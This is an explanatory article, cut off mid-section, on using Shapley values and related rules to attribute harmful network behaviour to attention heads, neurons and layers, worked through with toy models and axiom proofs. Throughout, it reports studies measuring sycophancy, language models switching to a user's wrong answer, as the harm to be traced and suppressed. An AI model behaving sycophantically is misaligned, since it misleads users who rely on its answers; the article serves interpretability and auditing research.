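# Shapley values for attributing harmful behaviour to the components of a neural network

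## Ablating components and the problem of order

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the parties that produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s. Each party's share is the average of what it adds to the result over every order in which the parties could join. Researchers have since applied the rule to neural networks, where the parties are components of the network and the result is something the network does. When a model flatters its users, or makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another, many components usually produce the behaviour together. An engineer who wants to repair the model, or an auditor who has to explain it, would like to know how much each component contributed to the behaviour.

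### The parts of a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, since the stream computes nothing itself.

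Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between tokens. Each head picks out the tokens that matter for the current one, reads part of the information in their vectors, and writes the result into the current token's vector. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and writes a fixed pattern back in proportion to the result. Some large models replace the single MLP layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Networks that process images often have filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image.

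Any of these can serve as a component, meaning a part of a trained network that an analyst treats as one unit. The analyst decides how finely to divide the network. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) splits a single head into the three signals from which it computes its output (the query, the key and the value), while a coarser study might take whole layers. A component can also have more than one job. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things because the model has more concepts to represent than neurons.

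The components' outputs add up in the residual stream, but their effects on behaviour usually don't. A late head's input includes the outputs of early heads, so switching off an early head also changes what the late one does. The final answer also often depends on which option scores highest, so the same contribution may decide the answer or leave it unchanged, depending on which other components are switched off.

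### Switching a component off

Researchers ablate a component to find out what it does. They replace its output with something uninformative while the model runs, and look at what changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the simplest version, which sets an attention head's output to zero. Others substitute the component's average output, or its output on a different input. Researchers use ablation because it gives causal evidence. Earlier work looked at which words a head attends to, but Kadem and Zheng recount that some heads with readable patterns turned out to be dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

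*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) sets out the procedure that much of this research follows. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out and a number that measures it. They decide how finely to divide the network, then ablate the pieces one after another to see which ones the behaviour depends on. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, is given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 17, so the measure is the probability the model gives to those numbers minus the probability it gives to 17 and below.

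The same procedure works for unwanted behaviour. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They gave multiple-choice science questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, once plainly and once with a remark from the user favouring a wrong option. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the remark but on which it switched to the user's wrong answer with it. Their sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the user's wrong answer. Setting a single head to zero raised accuracy on the questions with the remark by as much as 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain questions by at most 6 points.

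A gap in error rates can also measure harmful behaviour. For a model that screens loan applications, it could be the difference between two groups in how often the model turns down applicants who would have repaid. Both this gap and the sycophancy rate also fall when the model breaks, because a model that produces gibberish doesn't agree with users and makes as many mistakes about one group as about the other. Researchers therefore need a second measure of whether the model still works, such as the accuracy on plain questions that Chen, Ying and colleagues report next to the sycophancy rate.

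### Coalitions, scores and games

Ablating one component at a time leaves out most of the possible experiments, since an analyst can also switch off two components, or ten, or all but one. In game theory terms, the components left on form a coalition, written S. Because each component is either on or off, n components form 2ⁿ coalitions, so three components form eight and ten form 1,024. The behaviour score v(S) measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour when only the components in S are on. The components and the behaviour scores of all coalitions make up the game. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) sets up a game of this kind, with the units of a network as players, to compute Shapley values.

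Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, scored very small coalitions in real models by switching off every attention head and then restoring a few, starting with those ranked most important. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two of the 208 heads brought the sycophancy rate back to the intact model's 32%, so a coalition of two has the same score as the coalition of all 208. The MLP layers are not players here; they stay on throughout, so whatever they contribute is part of every score. In Mistral-7B, the rate stayed at 0% however many of the ranked heads Pandey restored, but a finer measure, the gap between the model's internal scores for the competing answers, moved by 0.56 towards agreement. The restored heads' measured contribution therefore depends partly on which behaviour score the analyst picks.

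When there are only a few components, a study can score every coalition. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) did this for a biological model of single-cell data. The components were features, which are patterns of activity that a second network had extracted from the model. For each of eight sets of three features, the study measured all seven ways of ablating one, two or three of them. The intact model provides the score for the eighth coalition, which contains all three features.

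### Three components

A toy model of the same size shows the difficulty. It has components A, B and C, and it behaves harmfully exactly when C and at least one of A and B are on. For example, A and B could be two heads that each detect the user's mistaken opinion, and C a later component that turns the opinion into an answer. Either head can pass the opinion to C, but without C the opinion doesn't affect the answer. Let the behaviour score be 1 when the model behaves harmfully and 0 when it doesn't.

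| Components on (S) | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 0 |
| A, C | 1 |
| B, C | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 |

Single ablation scores each component by how much removing it lowers the behaviour score when the rest of the model stays intact. Removing A leaves the coalition {B, C}, which still scores 1, so A gets 0. Removing B leaves {A, C}, which also scores 1, so B gets 0. Removing C leaves {A, B}, which scores 0, so C gets 1.

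These figures correctly predict what happens when one component is removed, but they are misleading as an account of what produces the behaviour, because removing A and B together ends it just as removing C does. The figures don't show this, and they look complete because they add up to 1, the full score of the intact model. Kadem and Zheng describe the general pattern: when two components do the same work, removing either has a small effect, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both has a large one.

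Switching on one component at a time, with the others off, also fails. The score stays at 0 each time because C needs A or B, and A and B each need C, so this test gives every component zero credit for the harm.

Interactions like these are common in trained networks. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ablated pairs of attention heads in a Gemma-2 model on prompts that induced sycophancy. The joint effect was 1.74 times the sum of the two separate effects for one pair, and less than a quarter of the sum for another. They measured these effects by KL divergence, which records how much the model's next-token probabilities change but not in which direction. The results therefore show that the heads interact on these prompts, but not whether ablating them made the model more or less sycophantic. Some heads also do little until another head fails, then take over its function.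 *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tries to find such backup components systematically.

### Removing components one after another

If single ablation misses A and B because each compensates for the loss of the other, a natural remedy is to remove the components in sequence, without restoring any, and attribute to each the drop in score when it is removed. The score starts at that of the intact model and ends at that of the model with all of them removed, so the drops add up to the difference between the two in any order.

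Who gets the charge is another matter. Take the order A, B, C. Removing A changes nothing, because B still supplies C. Removing B then brings the score from 1 to 0. By the time C goes there is nothing left to lose, and B carries the whole blame. In the order B, A, C the same thing happens with the names exchanged, and the blame falls on A. If C goes first, the score drops at once and C carries it all. These are the six possible orders:

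| Order of removal | Score at the start and after each removal | Component that gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | B |
| A, C, B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | A |
| B, C, A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | C |
| C, A, B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | C |
| C, B, A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | C |

The model is the same in every row, and A and B play identical roles in it, but the first order attributes the harmful behaviour to B and none of it to A. Adding components instead of removing them does not solve the problem, because adding them in the order C, B, A passes through the same coalitions as removing them in the order A, B, C, and attributes the behaviour to the same component.

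This problem also arises in practice. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, removes the connections between components one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output more than slightly. When Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output, ACDC deleted the first head it came to and kept the second. They let the user choose the search order, and report one experiment, on a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, in which the order affected the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still lists this sensitivity among the method's limitations.

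Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse the same case, which they call an OR gate. They propose testing each component both by removing it from the intact model and by restoring it to a model in which everything else is corrupted. This works for a plain OR gate, since restoring either input brings the output back. But their analysis assumes that the gate feeds the output directly. In the three-component example, C lies between the gate and the output, so restoring A or B alone has no effect on the output while C is off.

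Another response is to try several orders. *LAWFUL* (2026) prunes in eight random orders and keeps the smallest resulting set of components. This is sensible if the aim is to find a small set that can sustain the behaviour. But in the three-component example, pruning leaves either {A, C} or {B, C}, depending on whether A or B comes first in the order. The two sets are the same size and score equally well, so the rule doesn't determine which to keep, and neither set contains all the components that can produce the harm.

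One could also fix the order by a rule. In the sycophancy study, Chen, Ying and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads with those from the plain questions, beginning with the head that had the largest effect on its own. Replacing four heads reduced the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. This is useful for someone who wants to suppress the behaviour with few interventions, but it doesn't settle how to divide the drop of 86.5 points among the four heads, because a different order could have split it differently. In the three-component example, ranking by individual effect puts C first, after which A and B can never show any effect. Following the order in which the network computes doesn't help either if A and B run in parallel in the same layer.

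Is there a way to divide the effect among the components that doesn't depend on the order of removal? If so, could a safety analyst use the shares to decide which component to switch off, or to identify which ones could cause the harm again?

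## The Shapley value and its axioms

In a 1953 paper, Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over every order in which the components can be switched on. A component's marginal contribution is the change in the behaviour score when it joins the components that are already on. Its Shapley value is the mean of its marginal contributions over all n! possible orders of the n components (n × (n − 1) × … × 1, so six for three components). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

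For the three-component example the calculation fits in a small table.

| Order of switching on | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

In the first four orders, turning on C causes the harm because A or B is already on. In the last two, C comes first, and the harm starts when either A or B is turned on next. So C gets 2/3, and A and B get 1/6 each, although single ablation gave them zero. Averaging over the six orders of removal gives the same shares.

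### Two forms of one formula

Let N be the set of all components and, for a given order, let P be the set of components that come before component i. Then the Shapley value of i in the game v is

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all n! orders.

Many orders put the same components before i, and in all of those i makes the same marginal contribution. It saves work to group them. Take a coalition S that doesn't contain i. Its |S| members can come first in |S|! arrangements, then i joins, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 components can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements. Multiplying the two numbers gives the count of orders in which exactly S precedes i, so

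φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i.

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, write the same weight as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of the same size as S that i could join. This means i is equally likely to join at any position, and at each position every coalition of the right size is equally likely to come before it.

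With three components, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Adding A changes the score of {C} only, so A's value is 1/6. Adding C changes the scores of {A}, {B} and {A, B}, so C's value is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. For ten components, the second form requires 1,024 scores, while the first requires going through 3,628,800 orders for the same result.

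### What the axioms ask of a rule

Averaging over orders is one of several ways to stop the blame from depending on which component comes last. An analyst could instead split the harm equally among all components that ever make a difference, which gives A, B and C a third each, or give each component its largest marginal contribution, which is 1 for all three. Shapley's case for the average is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. A rule takes any game on the components and returns a share for each component. The axioms concern how the rule behaves across all such games, including those that no actual network will produce.

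Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole effect:

Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅), summed over all components i.

In a network, the whole effect is the score of the intact model minus its score with every component in the game ablated. Game theorists usually set v(∅) to 0, and Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, who applied the value to the filters of image classifiers, write the total as the intact model's score alone. The subtraction matters, though. A classifier that chooses between two labels will be right about half the time even if nothing in it works. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a small network that scored 337 points on average in the arcade game Space Invaders, and they read a share of 80 points as 23% of its performance. That is correct if the network scores nothing with all its parts disabled. A player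 that presses buttons at random scores 148. If the disabled network did as well as that, there would be only 189 points to divide, and 80 would be 42% of them. (Fakhar and Hilgetag call this property additivity, as does *Circuit Fingerprints*, which does subtract the empty score. Most of the literature keeps that word for a form of the next axiom.)

Linearity requires that for any two games v and w on the same components, and any numbers a and b,

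φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w).

Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, motivates linearity with players who are about to face one of two equally likely games. Before they know which, the prospect should be worth the average of the two games' values. In a language model, each prompt can be treated as a game. A sycophancy rate over 1,000 questions is then the average of 1,000 games, and linearity makes a head's share of the rate equal to the average of its shares on the individual questions. Likewise, a component's share of the gap in wrongful loan refusals between two groups is its share of one group's refusal rate minus its share of the other's. Ghorbani and Zou want linearity for a practical reason. Hospitals that use the same model but can't pool their patients' data can each compute the shares on their own patients and report only those shares, which someone else can then combine.

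This argument is good if the score is an average with fixed weights, but some scores aren't. Suppose an auditor measures the fraction of refused applicants who would have repaid. The number of refused applicants changes from coalition to coalition, so the bank's figure isn't a fixed-weight average of its branches' figures, and averaging the branches' shares doesn't give the bank's shares. Averages can also hide opposing effects. In digit classifiers trained without a penalty on large weights, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* found neurons that helped with some digits and hurt with others. These effects offset each other in a neuron's share of overall accuracy.

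Under the null player axiom, φᵢ(v) = 0 whenever v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S. Ghorbani and Zou's example is a neuron whose parameters are all zero. This axiom transfers from payments to causes most easily of the four, because if switching a component on never changes the behaviour, whatever else is on, no experiment in the game gives a reason to blame it. A and B are not null players, even though each scores 0 under single ablation, because adding either one to the coalition {C} changes the value.

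The converse isn't true, because a component with a Shapley value of 0 need not be a null player. To show that the formula takes interactions into account, Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that improve performance when both are present or both absent and harm it when only one is present. The formula does account for this interaction, but it can still give both neurons a value of 0. Suppose the score is 1 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. The first neuron to join lowers the score by 1 and the second raises it by 1, so each has a Shapley value of (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. Yet removing either one from the intact network lowers the score from 1 to 0.

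Equal treatment requires that φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) whenever v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j. A and B meet this condition because neither produces harm alone and each produces harm with C. When the game divides money, the axiom is a principle of fairness. In a study of causes, it needs a different justification, which is that no score in the game distinguishes A from B, so a rule based only on the scores has no basis for giving them different values. One could fairly object that an analyst should consider more than the scores, since the two components may sit in different layers and do different work.

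### Dividends

The proof that these four axioms single out one rule breaks a game down into simpler ones. The dividend of a set T, written d(T), is the part of the behaviour score that appears only when every member of T is on. To calculate it, start with d(∅) = v(∅) and work upwards. For each larger set, take its score and subtract the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it, including the empty one:

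d(T) = v(T) − Σ d(R), summed over all sets R inside T other than T itself.

In the three-component example no component scores anything alone, so the single dividends are 0. The pair A, B also scores 0. The pairs A, C and B, C score 1 each, and there is nothing to subtract, so their dividends are 1. With all three on the score is still 1, but the two pairs already account for 2, which leaves the full set with a dividend of 1 − 2 = −1. If A, B and C stand for 1 when the component is on and 0 when it is off, the whole game becomes

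v = AC + BC − ABC.

When all three are on, the first two terms count the same harm twice, and the third takes one of the counts away.

Biologists have used this expansion on living things. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, looked at how well yeast survives ultraviolet light when researchers knock out several of five repair genes at once. They had results for 21 of the 32 possible combinations, predicted the rest by regression, and dropped the small terms. What remained was

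RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3·RAD24 + 0.15 REV3·ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24·ELG1),

where each gene's name stands for 1 if the gene is intact and 0 if it isn't. RAD18 is a factor in every term, as C is in the toy model. Kaufman and colleagues read each term as a pathway that fails as soon as any of its genes goes, but they warn that genes in the same term need not interact physically. Likewise, the term AC doesn't show that head A writes anything that C reads directly. Other components, which stay on throughout and so never appear in the formula, could carry the signal between them.

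### Why only one rule satisfies all four axioms

The axioms allow only one attribution for the game that scores c when all members of a non-empty set T are on and 0 otherwise.

1. A component outside T never changes the score. By the null player axiom its share is 0.
2. Any two members of T make the same difference to every coalition without them, because the score stays at 0 as long as one of them is missing. By equal treatment all members of T get the same share.
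3. By efficiency the shares add up to c. Each member of T therefore gets c/|T|.

Now take any game v. By the way dividends are defined, v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all sets inside S. That makes v the sum of simple games of the kind just described, one for each non-empty set T with c = d(T), plus the constant v(∅). In a constant game every component is a null player and gets 0. Linearity then says that the shares in v are the sums of the shares in the simple games:

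φᵢ(v) = Σ d(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

So at most one rule can satisfy the four axioms, and it remains to check that the average over orders does. In any one order the marginal contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), as the drops did when components were removed in sequence, and averaging preserves that total. A null player's marginal contributions are all 0, so their average is 0. Marginal contributions in av + bw are a times those in v plus b times those in w, and averaging preserves this too. For equal treatment, each order can be paired with the one that swaps i and j. Player i adds in one order what j adds in the other, so their averages are equal. The average over orders is therefore the only rule that satisfies the axioms, and the dividend formula is a third way to compute it.

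For the toy model, the dividend formula splits AC and BC into halves and −ABC into thirds. A and B each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. In the shortened yeast formula, RAD18 gets half of 0.55 plus a third of 0.45, or 0.425 out of 1.

The number of subsets grows quickly with the number of components, and the 12 attention heads in one layer of GPT-2 already form 4,096. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) therefore keeps only the dividends of single heads and pairs, and splits each pair's dividend in half. The paper defends this shortcut for systems whose larger interactions are weak or mostly redundant, and it reports negative dividends for triples. The toy model is redundant in this sense, and the shortcut gives A and B 1/2 each and C 1. This preserves the ranking, which may be enough for choosing which heads to prune, but the shares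 add up to twice the total harm.

### Young's theorem

A sceptic may object most to the step in the proof that uses linearity. The equal three-way split from earlier satisfies efficiency, null player and equal treatment, and fails only linearity. Rejecting it therefore requires caring about how the rule treats AC, BC and −ABC as separate games, none of which is the network's actual game.

H. Peyton Young found a way around this, in an article published in 1985. The working paper behind it, Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaces both linearity and the null player axiom with a condition called strong monotonicity. Compare two games v and w on the same components. If component i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in v as in w, then i's share in v must be at least as large as in w. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model,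 and that afterwards a certain head adds at least as much to the sycophancy rate as before, whichever other heads are on. A rule that then lowered this head's share would be hard to defend. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. (Young's symmetry is anonymity, which implies equal treatment.)

If i makes the same marginal contributions in two games, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so i must get the same share in both. The proof needs only this consequence of strong monotonicity. Young's version also assumes that two disjoint coalitions score at least as much together as the sum of their separate scores. Networks often break this assumption. For example, if two heads can each produce the full score of 1 alone, they would have to score at least 2 together. The theorem holds without the assumption, and the proof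 is shorter.

The proof is by induction on the number of non-empty sets with non-zero dividends. If there are none, the score never changes, and equal treatment and efficiency give every component 0. Suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value on all games with fewer than k such sets, and take a game with k of them. If a component is missing from one of these sets, deleting that set's term leaves the component's marginal contributions, and therefore its share, unchanged. In the smaller game, that share is already known to be the Shapley value. The remaining components belong to every non-empty set with a non-zero dividend. Switching off any one of them removes every term, so they are interchangeable and get equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total of those shares.

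In the toy model, A is missing from the term BC, so deleting that term leaves A's share unchanged. The reduced game is AC − ABC. B is missing from AC, so B gets what it would get in −ABC alone, which is −1/3. A and C belong to both terms, so their shares are equal. The reduced game scores 0 with everything on, so A and C have 1/3 between them and get 1/6 each. A's share in the full game is therefore also 1/6. The same argument gives B 1/6 in the full game, which leaves 2/3 for C.

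Strong monotonicity is a better foundation for a causal analysis than linearity, because it makes a component's share depend only on what switching that component does in each possible state of the others, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by its effect. Young points out that the null player axiom and linearity together already imply this dependence: if i's marginal contributions are the same in v and w, i is a null player in v − w and gets 0 there, so its shares in v and w are equal. Hart notes that the proof also uses symmetry in an essential way, and that other rules, such as weighted versions of the Shapley value, also make shares depend only on marginal contributions.

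Hart describes another way to derive the Shapley value, developed with the economist Andreu Mas-Colell, that uses only the game itself and the smaller games inside it. It assumes that v(∅) = 0 and gives every coalition S a second number, its potential p(S), with p(∅) = 0. Within each coalition, the drops in potential from removing one member at a time must add up to the coalition's score. This fixes all the potentials. In the example, the single components and the pair {A, B} have potential 0. For {A, C} and {B, C}, the two drops must add up to 1, so each pair has potential 1/2. For all three components, 3p − (0 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so p = 2/3. Removing A lowers the potential from 2/3 to 1/2, a drop of 1/6, and removing C lowers it from 2/3 to 0, a drop of 2/3. These drops are the Shapley values, so a component's Shapley value can be found by ablating it alone and measuring the change in potential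 instead of the change in behaviour score.

### The Banzhaf value and the case for efficiency

All of these routes rely on efficiency, which is where dividing money differs most from attributing causes. If three partners have earned a sum of money, all of it has to go to someone. Causal effects have no fixed total to divide. When a behaviour needs two heads, removing either one ends it completely, so an engineer can correctly report an effect of 100% for each. Single ablation measures effects of this kind, which, as Hart observes, don't in general add up to the total. In the three-component example they do, but only by coincidence.

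Dubey, Neyman and Weber, in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, draw the line in a similar place. They regard efficiency as a natural requirement for fair division, but not for describing the prospects of playing different roles in a game. The best-known rule without it is the Banzhaf value, which takes its name from John Banzhaf, a lawyer who used it in the 1960s to measure voting power. It is the plain average of a component's marginal contributions over all coalitions that it could join:

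βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i.

In the toy model, each component can join four coalitions. A and B each change the score of one coalition, and C changes the score of three. Their Banzhaf values are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, which add up to 5/4 rather than the total harm of 1. Dividing each value by 5/4 gives 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which add up to 1. But the divisor changes from game to game, so the rescaled rule is no longer linear, and averaging a component's shares on separate prompts no longer gives its share on all the prompts together.

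The Banzhaf value is a valid causal quantity. It is the expected effect of switching a component on when a fair coin decides whether each of the others is on. The Shapley value is also an expected effect, but the number of other components that are on is drawn first, with every number equally likely, and then a set of that size is drawn at random. In large models, the two methods weight these sets, or coalitions, very differently. With 101 components, about 96% of the coalitions in a component's Banzhaf value contain between 40 and 60 of the other 100, but the Shapley value gives coalitions of those sizes only 21% of the weight. A language model with half of its heads ablated may produce little but gibberish, which counts against the Banzhaf value, but the Shapley value puts considerable weight on models with even fewer heads.

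Without efficiency, the analyst has to choose a probability distribution over coalitions. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains that, among weighted averages of marginal contributions, symmetry leaves the semivalues, in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues, but the Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency. An auditor who wants to state what percentage of the sycophancy rate each head accounts for has a reason to adopt efficiency, because the percentages need to add up to 100. An engineer who wants to predict the effect of a particular ablation doesn't need efficiency, and would do better to look at the score of the coalition left after that ablation than at any average.

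Il Idrissi and colleagues consider efficiency the only axiom essential for explaining models, since it ties the shares to a quantity that somebody wanted to explain. They think the others give Shapley values little support in this field, because all the axioms govern only how a rule combines the scores, not whether the scores were worth combining. If an analyst ablates B in the toy model by substituting its average output, and this average still carries enough of the user's opinion to activate C, then C alone scores 1, and so does every coalition that contains C. The intact model is unchanged and the total effect is still 1, but the Shapley values are now 0, 0 and 1, and they satisfy every axiom.

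## What permutation invariance does and does not guarantee

"Permutation-invariant" can refer to any of three properties, all of which the Shapley value has. The first is that the shares don't depend on the order in which an analyst removes the components. The second is anonymity, which means that renaming the components renames their shares and changes nothing else. The third is equal treatment, or the symmetry axiom, which means that two components get the same share if they make the same difference to every coalition. Other rules can have one of these properties without the rest. None of the three makes the shares independent of how the analyst divided the network into components.

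### Order, names and equal roles

Independence of order is the easiest property to achieve. When components were removed in sequence in the three-component example, the blame fell on A, B or C depending on the order. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence. But a rule that blames A for everything, whatever the scores, is also independent of order, and so is an average that gives some orders more weight than others. Both can give A and B different shares even though the two components play identical roles.

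Anonymity compares two games. Let π be a renaming, which assigns each component a new name from the same list, and let πS be the coalition S under its new names. The renamed game πv gives each coalition its old score, so (πv)(πS) = v(S). A rule is anonymous if, for every game and every renaming,

φⱼ(πv) = φᵢ(v), where j = π(i) is the new name of component i.

The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the symmetry axiom in this form. The average over orders satisfies it because a renaming turns each order into another with the same marginal contributions under new names, and all orders have equal weight.

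Equal treatment compares two components within one game, and it follows from anonymity. If components i and j make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them, swapping their names leaves the game unchanged, so anonymity implies that they receive equal values.

1. A coalition that contains both or neither is the same set after the swap, so it has the same score in πv as in v.
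2. A coalition that contains only j has the form R ∪ {j}. Its score in πv is v(R ∪ {i}), which equals v(R ∪ {j}) by assumption. The same holds for coalitions that contain only i.
3. The games πv and v are therefore identical. Anonymity gives φⱼ(πv) = φᵢ(v), and hence φⱼ(v) = φᵢ(v).

A rule can treat interchangeable components equally without being permutation invariant. One such rule uses the Shapley value if removing the component named A from the intact model changes nothing, and otherwise splits the effect equally among all components. Both methods treat interchangeable components equally, so the rule does too in any single game. In the three-component example, it gives C, the component required for the harm, a share of 2/3. If the names A and C are exchanged, the same component gets 1/3.

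Anonymity also implies a weaker property that is still stronger than equal treatment. Casajus (2012), in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*, calls it strong symmetry. Under strong symmetry, if a renaming of the components leaves every score unchanged, each component gets the same share as the one whose name it takes. If the toy model gains a component D that does exactly what C does, the harm needs at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D. Equal treatment makes A's share equal to B's and C's equal to D's. It doesn't link A to C, because with only B on, adding A changes nothing, while adding C produces the harm. But swapping A with C and B with D at the same time leaves every score unchanged, so strong symmetry makes all four shares equal, at 1/4 each.

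These distinctions don't affect the Shapley value, because equal treatment and the other three axioms already determine it completely. They matter to anyone who designs a new attribution rule and tests it only on pairs of interchangeable components.

### Equivariant, not invariant

A function is invariant under renaming if renaming the components leaves its output unchanged, and equivariant if its output undergoes the same renaming. The vector of Shapley values is equivariant. In the toy model, the shares of A, B and C, in that order, are (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and they become (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) after A and C exchange names.

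An invariant attribution vector is undesirable because it would carry no information about the components. If the vector stayed the same after every renaming π, then φⱼ(v) = φⱼ(πv). For an anonymous rule, φⱼ(πv) = φᵢ(v) when π takes i to j, so i and j would have equal shares. Since some renaming takes any i to any j, all components would have equal shares in every game.

Some summaries of the vector of Shapley values are permutation-invariant, such as the total, the largest share, or the number of components needed to cover 90% of the effect. An auditor can compare these between two separately trained models. Comparing head 3 in one model with head 3 in the other is riskier, because nothing in training ensures that the two heads have the same function.

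### Reordering neurons and swapping layers

In a network, the counterpart of anonymity is that reordering a hidden layer's neurons, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change what the next layer receives. A hidden layer turns its input x into h = σ(Wx + b), where σ applies the same function to each entry separately, and the next layer receives Uh. Each neuron has one row of the weight matrix W, one entry of b and one column of U. If a permutation matrix P reorders all three together, the hidden layer computes σ(PWx + Pb) = Pσ(Wx + b), because σ treats every entry alike. The next layer then receives UPᵀPσ(Wx + b), which equals Uσ(Wx + b) because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

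For instance, suppose a layer has two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with outgoing weights 2 and 3. The output is 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x). Exchanging the neurons along with all their weights only reverses the order of the sum, so the output stays the same. Exchanging the incoming weights alone gives 2·max(0, −x) + 3·max(0, x), so at x = 1 the output is 3 instead of 2.

The argument also works with some of the neurons ablated, as long as each neuron's replacement value, whether zero or its own average, moves with it. Every coalition then keeps its score after the reordering, so each neuron keeps its share. The same is true of the filters in a layer, attention heads that run in parallel, and experts if the router's outputs move with them. One can easily test software that computes the shares by reordering a layer, running the computation again, and checking that each neuron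 has the same share as before. If exact shares change, the program may be applying the stored averages to the wrong neurons. Estimated shares will agree only up to sampling error.

Anonymity doesn't cover swapping two layers, because the swap can change what the network computes, and the new game is then not a renaming of the old one. Order matters in the same way in arithmetic, where doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, but adding 1 and then doubling gives 8. In the toy model, if C's layer moved ahead of the layer with A and B, C would run before either head had written the user's opinion into the stream. The harmful answer would never appear, and every score and share would be 0.

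The orders in the Shapley formula often switch on late components before early ones, but the network still runs its components in the usual order. Ghorbani and Zou put the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, into a single game, because a game on one layer alone leaves out interactions with neurons elsewhere. A random order may therefore begin with a filter from the last layer, but that filter still runs after the ones in earlier layers.

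Some changes preserve the function without being renamings, and these can alter the shares. Suppose the components are the individual numbers in the residual stream, the stream is (1, 1), and the model outputs the sum. Under zero ablation, each number has a share of 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and adjust the weights to match, the same vector becomes (√2, 0) and the output weights also become (√2, 0). The output is still 2, but the shares are now 2 and 0. This problem doesn't arise for neurons because the activation function σ acts on each of them separately, so rotating the axes of a hidden layer in general changes what it computes.

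### Cutting the same network differently

All three properties are relative to a list of components that the analyst wrote. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever component A or component B is on. A and B are interchangeable, so each gets 1/2. Now suppose B is a whole attention layer, and the analyst decides to look at its heads.

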